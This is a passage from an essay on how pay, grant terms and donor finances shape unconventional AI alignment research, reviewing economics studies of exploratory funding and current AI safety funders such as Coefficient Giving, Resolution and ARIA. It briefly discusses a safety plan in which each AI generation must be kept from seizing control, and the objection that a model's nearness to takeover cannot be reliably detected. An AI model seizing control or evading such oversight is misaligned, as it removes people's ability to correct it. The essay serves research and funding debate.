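In the terms of Manso's model, MIRI's leaders believed that too few later periods remained to benefit from exploration. Slow progress also mattered, since a team close to a solution would have had less reason to stop. Neither a better-paid alternative nor a decisive negative result explains the decision well. AI companies may have contributed to the leaders' belief by moving so fast, but that influence is much less direct than hiring the researchers away.

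MIRI's decision also affected people it did not employ. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment mathematician whom MIRI once supported, wrote that MIRI had "essentially declared defeat" and that many people concluded every similar approach was doomed. She thinks MIRI did solid work but was insular, poorly organised and too little interested in earlier research. In her view, agent foundations later lost some of its following because newcomers mistook a judgement on MIRI for a judgement on the subject.

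### The case for concentration

Several researchers think the field has good reasons to gather around current models, many of them unrelated to pay. One is access to the best systems. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, more than any university could provide. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the publication that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best systems. But access varies inside the companies too, and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

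Speed is another factor. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers a very long time at the frontier. Experiments on existing models can show within days that an idea is wrong, while a theorist may spend years on an elegant idea that turns out to be mistaken. Adam Shai, who has his own disagreements with the mainstream, made this point to fellow sceptics, saying that turning an idea into an experiment persuades others and keeps researchers from fooling themselves.

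Researchers' beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive matter most. If a researcher sees a 20 percent chance that it is more than ten years away, an agenda that needs ten years is worth only a fifth of what it would be with unlimited time. A method half as good that works next year is then the better choice. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years might see even writing papers as a waste of time.

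Near-term work is essential to Marks's plan, in which each generation of AI has to be safe enough not to seize control and useful enough to help people make the next one safe. On this view, a small improvement to today's model also benefits its successor, because today's model will help with the research on it. Ngo objects that nobody has a reliable signal of how close a model is to taking over, so the plan could appear to be working until it failed. The plan gives theorists less to do only if each generation can help make the next one safe.

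These arguments justify a large conventional field more easily than a uniform one. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that close ties among researchers, companies and donors concentrate the field in a few clusters when it should diversify. There is also some direct evidence of pressure inside the companies. Hilton, who was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said he was "relatively well-insulated" from its commercial side but thought this would probably be harder now. An anonymous former OpenAI employee said the company's review of publications affects which projects people are willing to start.

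### Telling crowding out from reasoned abandonment

People can be sincerely wrong about their own motives, so their behavior when incentives change is better evidence than what they say. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 has created an unusual chance to observe this, because many employees can expect to become rich enough to ignore salaries. If a good number of its safety researchers then leave to work on agent foundations or other unconventional agendas, pay was probably holding them back. If they stay, retire, or fund more conventional work, they probably prefer conventional work on its merits, though habit and friendships could also keep them where they are.

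It would also help to know where people go when they leave an agenda. People who were crowded out should move mainly to AI companies and well-funded topics, while those who lost faith in an idea should end up in a wider range of fields, as when Alice took up governance. Few enough people worked on agent foundations in 2020 that one person could list them all, with their later jobs and pay.

Researchers who abandon an agenda on its merits should also leave an argument that others can check. The DeepMind team published the test that its tool failed, and researchers elsewhere could repeat it. Ngo proposes that people state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and say publicly if one proves false. A theorist could write down which result would make the agenda not worth continuing. If theorists mostly left before any such result appeared, and those who stayed saw no new objection,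 incentives or shrinking deadlines would be the more likely explanation for the departures.

To detect Wentworth's kind of selection, researchers would have to look at people who never felt pushed. They could guarantee a group of newcomers equal pay for several years, regardless of output, and see how many stayed with hard problems. If most still moved to easier ones, that would suggest money and reviewers were not the main obstacle. If most stayed, some of the departures that now look like reasoned abandonment were responses to the demand for early results.

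## Tests of funding designs that protect exploration

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, gives some American biomedical scientists close to guaranteed support regardless of their early results. It employs them at their own universities and lets them choose what to study. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared the work of these scientists with that of similar scientists who depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States.

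### Five years and a lenient first review

An HHMI appointment ran for five years, and most investigators could expect at least one renewal. The first review was lenient, and anyone who lost the appointment still received reduced funding for two more years. A standard NIH grant paid for a project the scientist had described in advance, usually for three to five years, and renewal depended on success. HHMI's terms are close to the best contract for exploration in Manso's theory, and they mainly remove the obstacle of a short time horizon.

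Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared the change in the investigators' output with the change among 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, giving more weight to scientists whose previous records most resembled the investigators'. For example, if the investigators went from two highly cited papers to five while the comparison group went from two to three, the estimated effect would be two papers.

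HHMI appointments raised the number of papers investigators published by 39 percent and the number among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. Each paper was therefore about 40 percent more likely to be in that top 1 percent (1.96/1.39 = 1.41). The investigators also published more papers that attracted fewer citations than any of their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. Changes in their papers' keywords suggest that they moved into new topics.

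The weighting could only balance what was in a scientist's record. HHMI's selection committee was looking for people about to do important work, and its members may have known about unpublished results or heard good things from colleagues. Some investigators might have had their best years even without HHMI's support. HHMI also gave them more money and prestige, so we can't tell from the study how much of the effect came from tolerance of failure. Choosing at random among HHMI's finalists would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

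Separate evidence suggests that HHMI's two years of reduced funding could matter. Tham (2020) studied NIH-funded laboratories whose renewals arrived late. Over the two years around the delay, these laboratories spent over 20 percent less in an average month and over 90 percent less at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in payments to employees, though scientists with other grants cut less. A small alignment group whose grant is renewed late could therefore lose important staff before the money arrives.

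### Paying people to run a lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning people to pay schemes. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, its price, and the recipe and colour of the lemonade. In a letter, the previous manager described a fairly profitable strategy for the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The school was the best location, but lemonade sold well there only with a very different recipe and price.

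Participants earned money in francs, worth one US cent each.

| Pay scheme | What participants received | Share at the school in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 50 francs a period | 60% |
| Pay for performance | Half of all profits | 40% |
| Exploration | Half of the profits from the last ten periods | 80% |
| Exploration with dismissal | The same, but the experiment ended after ten periods if profits so far were below 800 francs | 45% |
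| Exploration with dismissal and severance | The same, plus 250 francs for anyone dismissed | 65% |

The threat of dismissal removed most of the benefit of the exploration scheme, because participants could reach 800 francs safely by following the old manager's advice. A severance payment of $2.50 restored more than half of the lost benefit. Among participants paid for performance, the risk-averse were the least likely to find the best strategy.

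The fixed wage is the most interesting case for alignment. Failure didn't reduce people's pay, yet they explored less than those on the exploration scheme, trying other locations in 60 percent of the first ten periods compared with 82 percent. They were also less systematic, with only 55 percent keeping careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent on the exploration scheme. A funder of agent foundations can easily tolerate failure, but without an agreed measure of success it has no basis for a later reward, so its grants may work more like the fixed wage.

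The experiment took about an hour, and participants earned $24 on average. They got feedback after every period, and the designers had made sure there was a better strategy to find, an assurance alignment researchers don't have. *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, a registered trial that began in March 2025, repeats the comparison of the first three pay schemes.

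### How reviewers score unusual proposals

Most funders ask experts to score proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*) ran a real grant competition at an American medical school to see how reviewers treat new ideas. They collected 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases and recruited 142 accomplished researchers to judge them. Each reviewer scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

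A librarian gave each proposal keywords from the standard vocabulary for medical research. Boudreau and colleagues then counted the pairs of keywords in each proposal that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of medical papers, and ranked the proposals by the percentage of their pairs that were new. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so six new pairs would give it a score of about 9 percent.

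Reviewers gave somewhat better scores to proposals with a little novelty than to those with almost none, and mainly penalized the most novel fifth. A straight-line estimate, which misses this pattern, puts the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel one, roughly the standard deviation of all the scores. Reviewers like these would probably welcome a new twist on interpretability and mark down a proposal that combined fields nobody had combined before.

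Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal also scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did, perhaps because they could see more of its faults. Since reviewers were assigned at random, this effect of expertise is causal. If only the closest experts had scored each proposal, its place in the ranking would have moved by more than 30 positions on average.

The evidence on novelty is weaker because novelty cannot be randomly assigned to proposals. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for each proposal's topic, length, references and author's record, and adding more controls hardly changed the estimate. They still could not rule out that highly novel ideas are worse on average. Novel drug candidates, after all, won approval less often than conventional ones, though they were worth more. A reviewer who can give only a single score for impact cannot indicate that an idea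 will probably fail but would be extremely valuable if it worked.

Averaging the scores makes this worse. Suppose four reviewers give one proposal 6, 6, 6 and 6 and another 10, 8, 3 and 2. The first wins with an average of 6 against 5.75. If each reviewer had a "golden ticket", which funds one proposal whatever the others think, the second could be funded. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests that the NIH randomly choose which review panels get golden tickets and then track the novelty and impact of what the panels fund. The danger is that a reviewer uses the ticket on an idea whose faults the other three have correctly seen.

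Funders could also choose different reviewers. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) reports a field experiment in which 354 people judged 101 entries in a NASA competition to design a robotic arm, and argues that a mix of expertise among evaluators helps an organisation recognise innovation.

### Competitive and block funding in Japan

Scientists receive some funding without submitting a proposal for review. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) distinguishes funds that scientists compete for from those they receive without actively competing, such as block funding, which a government pays directly to universities. Japanese professors have long had both, and in the early 2000s a professor's group typically got about $25,000 a year in block funds.

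Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, surveyed scientists in Japan about the projects behind papers published between 2001 and 2006. They counted a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the university. They measured a paper's novelty by how rarely other papers cited the same pairs of journals together. On average, the competitively funded papers were about a sixth of a standard deviation more novel, although the researchers had expected competition to produce more conventional work.

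The average combines opposite results for different groups of researchers. Competitive funding was associated with more novel papers among associate and full professors (0.60 points on the study's scale) but less novel ones among assistant professors (0.60 − 0.94 = −0.34). With block funding, assistant professors' papers were more novel than those of their senior colleagues. The difference associated with competitive funding was 0.40 points among men and −0.55 among women, though women led only 5 percent of the projects. Researchers outside the seven most prestigious universities also seemed to gain less from competition, but this could be due to chance.

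Review panels may reject unusual ideas from people without a reputation, or the grant itself may make junior scientists more careful. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues looked at whether each project had gone as planned. Even in projects that stuck to the plan, competitive funding was less favorably associated with novelty for junior researchers than for other researchers, which suggests that panels were filtering out their unusual ideas. The gap was much larger in projects that changed course, so the obligations of a grant may also have constrained junior researchers. Wang and colleagues admit that the test is imperfect.

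Scientists were not randomly assigned to one type of funding or the other. The survey also started from published papers, so it missed unusual projects that led to no publication. The novelty measure gives higher scores to unusual combinations of fields, so a mathematician who proved a surprising theorem while citing the usual journals would not score as novel.

The Japanese results suggest that stable funding matters most to researchers who are not yet established, but the HHMI study covers only scientists who already were. None of these studies shows how HHMI's terms would affect a promising beginner. This is a serious gap for alignment, a young field in which many people with unusual ideas have short track records. Block funding would spare them cautious review and frequent renewal, but it pays everyone in an eligible post, including people who have stopped trying.

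### The price of a new topic

A funder might also try to increase exploratory research by offering money for it. The NIH does this when it asks for applications on a topic it considers neglected. Myers (2020) used those requests in *The Elasticity of Science* to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on.

An earlier version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the most concrete figure. Moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which Myers describes as a qualitatively small change, required four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies an increase from about $333,000 to about $1.33 million. If a second step of the same size also required a fourfold increase, the total would be about $5.3 million. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that a large change of subject could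 quickly become unaffordable.

Scientists responded far more to how well a request for grant applications fitted their previous work than to its budget. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity to previous work affected the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. A large new fund for agent foundations would therefore mostly attract logicians, learning theorists and others whose work is already close to the field, and few interpretability researchers would move.

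However, the 2018 version found that directed and undirected research had quite similar costs and benefits. In the published version, Myers concludes that targeted grants may more than make up for their extra cost by attracting more productive scientists.

The sums may be very different for a theorist, who has no laboratory to re-equip. A theorist still has to learn a new literature and give up a reputation in the old one, while a beginner has much less to give up. On the simplest reading of Myers's figure, $10 million a year would move seven established scientists a short distance or support 66 newcomers at $150,000 each. The newcomers would know less and need experienced people to teach them. The difficulty of switching fields can also protect an agenda, because it gives researchers a reason to stay as long as somebody keeps paying them. Once the money stops and they have moved to another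 field, bringing them back would be expensive.

### Programme managers with discretion

DARPA and its imitators put one person in charge of a programme for a few years. The manager sets milestones and can stop work that misses them. The manager can also choose projects without following reviewers' scores, so cautious reviewers cannot block a project. DARPA's support for the FinFET is a famous success, but people remember it, like PARC, because it worked.

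The best quantitative evidence I know of for this design comes from comparing funded and rejected projects at ARPA-E, the American agency that applies the model to energy.

 

Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney examined its internal records in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2018) and found that its programme directors preferred proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of them. The directors would probably have chosen the proposal with scores of 10, 8, 3 and 2.

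Choosing bolder proposals does not guarantee better results. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) covers 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. They patented more than both rejected applicants and other clean-energy start-ups. They did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not detectably better than the other start-ups. The sample is small, and the agency presumably rejected some applicants for good reasons. The business results suggest that a good manager cannot make up for the lack of a buyer. DARPA has an advantage because the armed forces may want what it develops.

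The design depends heavily on one person's judgement. A manager with a mistaken theory of alignment could devote a whole programme to it, and one who leaves after four years may leave a ten-year project unfinished. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has a programme on AI safety, runs the same risks.

### Lotteries

In a typical grant lottery, reviewers remove the proposals they consider unsound and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for unconventional ideas. A lottery reduces the effect of reviewers' caution, because a strange proposal that passes the screening has the same chance as a fashionable one. It doesn't address short time horizons or the lack of a buyer for the research. The screening can still exclude the strangest proposals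 if reviewers are too cautious, or lead the funder to pay for bad research if they are too lenient.

*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) surveyed applicants for the New Zealand grants. Of those who replied, 63 percent accepted random allocation for Explorer Grants, and 40 percent accepted it for other grants. This shows that scientists will tolerate a lottery for risky work, but the survey did not test whether the winners do better research.

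A lottery would make that easy to study in principle, since only luck separates the winners from the losers. But breakthroughs are rare. If 5 percent of winners and 2 percent of losers eventually produced one, a study would need nearly 600 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be about as large as the whole technical AI safety field in the 2025 estimate, so an alignment lottery could measure only more common outcomes, such as whether people stay with an agenda.

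### Prizes

A prize can reward work that has no buyer in the market. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. Prizes attracted many more entries and improved the quality of patents in the same field. The society rotated some prize categories on a fixed schedule, so the effect was not just a result of it choosing technologies that were already advancing. Medals mattered more than money, perhaps because they helped manufacturers sell machines.

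Few alignment results are as easy to judge as a reaper, which judges could watch cut a field of wheat. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's imaginary Alice couldn't solve. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000. Nobody had a solution, so most of the prizes went to ideas that got around known objections. A contest like this can find new people cheaply, but it can't support them through years of work, because entrants have to pay their own way until they win. If the prize were larger and had a precise target, people might satisfy the wording without solving the problem.

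### Focused research organisations

A focused research organisation is a non-profit with a full-time team, a fixed budget and one technical goal, such as a tool or dataset that many scientists need. It typically plans to finish in five to seven years. It is meant for work that is too large and too much like engineering for a university laboratory, but that no investor would fund because others could use the result for free. This addresses the lack of a buyer, and it also spares staff from relying on short grants during the organisation's planned life.

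The non-profit Convergent Research began setting up such organisations in 2021, so even the earliest are only now nearing the end of their planned lives. It is therefore too soon to compare a completed group of them with what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. They are also likely to look successful by their own standards, since each starts with a goal its founders think they can reach.

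The design would suit shared interpretability tools, or software for checking proofs about AI systems. It would suit agent foundations poorly, because researchers in that field are still working out what to build. An organisation that commits $30 million to one plan can also find in its second year that the plan was wrong, after hiring all its staff to carry it out.

### When to stop

Any funder that protects slow work will sometimes protect work that should end. Suppose a donor supports ten alignment agendas, only one of which can succeed. After five years, the chance of appearing to make progress is 60 percent for the good agenda and 20 percent for each of the others. A donor who drops every agenda without visible progress has a 40 percent chance of dropping the good one.

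Suppose five more years would raise the good agenda's chance of showing progress to 90 percent. On average, 7.6 agendas would have shown nothing by the first review, so funding them all for those five years would cost $38 million. This would raise the chance of keeping the good agenda by 30 percentage points, which is worth the money only if the agenda's success is worth more than about $127 million. A method that prevented a catastrophe would be worth far more than that. But the same reasoning could justify funding almost anything forever, so the decision depends on whether one of the ten agendas can really succeed and whether ten years is soon enough.

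Better measures of progress would lower the cost more than waiting longer would. If a test at five years identified the good agenda 80 percent of the time instead of 60, the donor would have much less reason to wait. Researchers are also more likely to follow Ngo's suggestion and commit honestly to a stopping point if they can stop without losing their income. HHMI's two years of reduced funding and the lemonade stand's severance pay offer that kind of protection.

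## Who pays for unconventional alignment research

Most of the money for AI safety work outside the AI companies comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The foundation expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

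Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a grant-making platform, lists 13 funders as of 1 November. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Some of that money is counted twice, because several funders pass on grants from others. The totals also include policy work and training courses, so they are a poor guide to how much reaches unconventional research.

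| Source | Money | Length and conditions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2026 | Large grants often cover two or three years | One grantmaker and usually one other person |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million in 2026 | A main yearly round, plus quick grants | Part-time recommenders, then two donors |
| Lightcone Commons | About $45 million in its first round | Aims for a round every month | Part-time evaluators, then donors |
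| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million in total | Ends in 2027 | One programme director |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | £27 million in total | 60 grants in the first cohort | A government institute |
| Foresight Institute | Usually $30,000 to $100,000 a grant | Milestones within one to three years | Staff, with outside advisers |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in credits a project | Usable only on the company's own service | The company |

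### Mathematics and the Resolution grant

Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving made the estimate of $40 million a year that came up in Braun and Shlegeris's exchange. He counted the foundation's grants for technical research that used mathematical methods to seek higher assurance of safety, if the researchers were trying to reduce misalignment risk and knew the LessWrong literature very well. He was working from memory and thought he had probably missed some grants. Many of the grants were only a few months old, so the foundation had not yet paid out all of the money.

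That is about a ninth of what the foundation committed to AI safety in 2025, although the two periods only partly overlap. The four unconventional agendas had about 3 percent of the field's staff in 2025. The difference supports Shlegeris's view that funders are less biased against ambitious work than employers are. But Nadeau's criteria don't match those agendas exactly. They leave out Steven Byrnes's research on the brain, for instance, and could include mathematical work on debate, which AI companies have also pursued.

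In July 2026, about two months after Nadeau's estimate, a new non-profit, Resolution, announced the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and the group's computing needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, leads Resolution, and its founders include other members of the institute's alignment team and several people from Timaeus.

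In its launch post, Resolution argues that the companies' experiments can't provide much confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. Its researchers want reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well elsewhere. Those reasons could come from a better scientific theory of deep learning, or from a proof that a training method, such as debate, makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare given enough time and data. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual training closer to them. It doesn't expect to prove it for real neural networks.

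The second half of the bet is that AI models will do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments, while people choose the directions. Resolution thinks theory makes this safer, because a false idea has to get past two different checks, a proof and an experiment. Suppose models generate 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good, and each check passes every good idea and a fifth of the bad ones. One check leaves 100 good ideas and 180 bad ones. If the two checks' errors are unrelated, using both leaves 100 good ideas and 36 bad ones. The benefit would be smaller if the same model wrote the proof and designed the experiment, since one misunderstanding could cause errors in both.

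Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, in semi-independent divisions whose directors choose their own research and hires. Agent foundations is one area it is interested in, but the final list depends on which directors join. If 60 people cost $600,000 each a year, including computing power, the base grant would last three years. It could last longer while the staff is small, or run out much sooner if automation needs a lot of computing.

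The grant brings risks for the rest of the field. Several theoretical agendas that once had separate employers will depend on one organisation, which for now has only one funder. Resolution concedes that it may hire experienced researchers whom smaller groups need, and it doesn't currently plan to train people early in their careers, though it has a small budget for grants to outsiders.

### Two British programmes

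ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with an unusual plan. People and AI systems would build a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as a power grid, and write down what must never happen there. An AI could then control the grid only if a simple, trusted program had verified its proof that it would stay within those limits.

In late 2025 the programme's director, David Dalrymple, was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. As he recounts in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose models had improved so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He thought he would probably reject every applicant. A colleague suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the agency's chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team, about 30 percent of the programme's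 budget, to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

The programme's purpose also changed. Its new director, Nora Ammann, gives a second reason for the new direction in the programme's May 2026 thesis (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*): countries had become less likely to agree in time to require powerful AI to pass such checks. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where there are urgent problems and results come quickly.

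According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, contracts for theory and tools did not change when Dalrymple stepped back, but some of the theory projects have since closed. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic safety research, a form of agent foundations, as closed. A closed project may simply have reached the end of its contract, but the whole programme ends in 2027, and ARIA's unallocated money is for applications. A public agency can therefore start work that no company would pay for and still, within two years, shift toward quick results.

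The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spreads its money more widely. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, which has £27 million in total, so the 60 grants average at most £450,000. OpenAI gave the project $7.5 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft also back it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* presents the gift as support for independent research, including "conceptual approaches that can be pursued outside of frontier labs". The institute has since lost Irving and several alignment team researchers to Resolution, so a well-funded charity can draw people away from public research much as a company can.

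### Small grants and personal judgement

An individual with an unusual idea is more likely to apply to a smaller fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million to 114 organisations in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is paying a little over half and Moskovitz the rest. About 40 people can also make quick grants from personal budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. This resembles the golden ticket, because an applicant has to convince only one of them.

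The fund's donors can still change their minds. In October 2026 the fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, who wrote the streetlight essay, citing his public statements rather than his research. He had already received a quick grant, but the donors will not pay the rest.

Lightcone Commons, which LessWrong's Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, uses a similar system. Its 15 evaluators include Habryka, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, so unconventional theory should get a sympathetic hearing. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported individuals with modest grants since 2017, closed in August. According to Manifund, the fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025.

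Very small programmes can also fund work on neglected questions. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. In its first round, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500 each, which could pay for a few months of work.

The Foresight Institute seeks high-risk projects with large potential benefits for its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. But it prefers concrete milestones within one to three years, a team with proven expertise, and people who will work in person at its offices in San Francisco or Berlin. Applicants should also make AI central to how the project works. These criteria suit someone building a new tool better than someone trying to define what an agent is.

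### What companies pay for

Grants from AI companies usually favour experiments on current models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning AI models. Projects must involve models whose weights anyone can download. Work on the suggested topics, such as safeguards that survive further training, is useful and may produce surprises, but the credits would not help a theorist who needs a salary.

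The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million in 2023. The Forum now plans to spend what remains on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". Anthropic's four-month fellowships are more generous, but they also favour experiments that fit the company's priorities.

OpenAI's contribution to AISI's project is different because a separate institution chooses the research. Companies could therefore support unconventional alignment research without valuing it themselves, by giving money to a funder they don't control. The funding would still continue only if the companies chose to renew it.

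### Obstacles that money has and has not removed

Cautious review is less of a problem than it was. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, 12 days after first speaking with him. A cautious committee would probably have taken much longer. Tsimerman will use the money to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

But when individuals make quick decisions, a few people's opinions matter a lot. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide AI safety grants. 80,000 Hours warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that the shortage of grantmakers could delay the spending of new money for years. Both have an interest in attracting people to the job, and Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Still, the foundation also calls staff time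 its main constraint. A theorist whose work only a few dozen people can judge may have to wait until one of them has time.

Short grant terms remain the biggest problem. Coefficient Giving's recent grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI cover two and three years, which is long for this field but much shorter than an HHMI appointment. Most of these funders prefer shorter terms because they think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, which would make a ten-year grant pointless. But if they are wrong, they will have kept researchers on short agendas for no benefit.

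Donors can, for a while, fund research that nobody will buy. Resolution nonetheless wants to show success with partly automated research before it raises larger sums. It also hopes its ideas will change how companies train models, so those companies are possible users of its work. ARIA found more likely users for its tools by turning to cybersecurity. Agent foundations still has almost no users except other theorists, so a donor who loses interest is hard to replace.

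Switching fields is becoming less expensive for some people. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 95 career transition grants by November 2026, averaging about $59,000. Resolution pays more than universities and most charities, although it won't match the shares that AI companies offer. Myers's findings suggest that such money will mostly attract people whose work is already close to alignment research, such as complexity theorists and learning theorists. The money does less for newcomers who need several years with an experienced mentor.

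### Fortunes that rise and fall with AI

Much of this philanthropy depends on the companies whose products it is meant to make safe. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic. They are also the two largest named donors to Lightcone Commons, so a researcher who applies to three funds may be asking the same two people for money.

Future donations could be tied even more closely to AI. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. So far only Anthropic has. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, called independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

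Anthropic has said it will put 5 percent of its shares into a charitable fund, but estimates of their value have already changed a lot. On 26 October, AFP estimated that the stake would be worth around $100 billion if the company reached the $2 trillion value investors hoped for (*From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026). Three weeks later, AFP put it at about $70 billion. The company's seven founders have also pledged 80 percent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But they can withdraw the pledge (Canelakes, 2026, *Voluntary, revocable*). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and much of the money may go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare.

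The whole sector is volatile, and Pollard mentions high borrowing costs and recent turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), the founder of Manifund, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose perhaps 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent relayed an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher. Chen also suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to such a crash.

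Suppose a donor has $500 million in AI shares and promises research groups $50 million a year for five years, selling shares to make each payment. The promises total only half of the fortune. But if the shares fall by 80 percent after the first payment, the remaining $450 million shrinks to $90 million, and the donor still owes $200 million. That covers the second payment and most of the third, and the groups get nothing in the last two years.

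The donor could have protected the plan by selling $250 million of shares at the start and keeping the cash. But if the shares had doubled after the first payment, a donor who sold early would have finished with $500 million, and one who didn't would have finished with $700 million. A donor who expects AI shares to rise will therefore be tempted to make short grants and keep the shares, which is the worst arrangement for a slow research agenda.

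Having several donors helps a research group only if the donors' finances are independent. If two unrelated donors each have a 10 percent chance of ruin, a group that relies on both has a 1 percent chance of losing both. If they own the same shares, the chance is 10 percent. Public agencies offer some protection because their budgets don't depend directly on share prices, but governments can cut those budgets for other reasons. Astralis, a foundation that expects to mobilise about $100 million in 2026, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, though it focuses on AI safety capacity and governance in Asia and Europe.

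Another of Chen's respondents suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That is plausible for urgent work on the next model, but money for agent foundations could be worth more, because a slowdown would give theorists the extra years they need just as their funding disappeared. A crash would probably also make salaries at AI companies less attractive, so anyone who still had money might find it easier to hire theorists.

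### Automated research as cheap exploration

If AI could do most of the research, a small grant might pay for far more exploration, and unstable funding would do less harm. AI's progress in mathematics is some evidence for this. Resolution argues for starting to automate alignment research now, citing AI's refutation of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It adds that AI coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, so models can now run experiments too.

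Besides proving theorems, open-ended research requires choosing which ones are worth proving and which experiments to run. People learn to make these choices through long experience and close mentoring. In Resolution's view, the best human researchers still make them better than current models do. Mistakes in these choices can be very hard to catch.

The successes with Erdős's problems came from letting AI work alone through a large set of well-defined questions. Resolution expects its own automation to start out more like ordinary programming with AI agents, in which people and models take turns building something large. That could save a lot of labour but would still take much of the researchers' time, so exploration might not become as cheap as the mathematical results suggest.

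Erdős had stated his conjecture precisely, so mathematicians could check whether an answer was right. Much of agent foundations is finding the right question, such as what it means for a system to keep its goals while it changes itself. Resolution similarly remarks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. A model can correctly prove a theorem about a bad definition, but nobody will learn anything about real AI from the proof.

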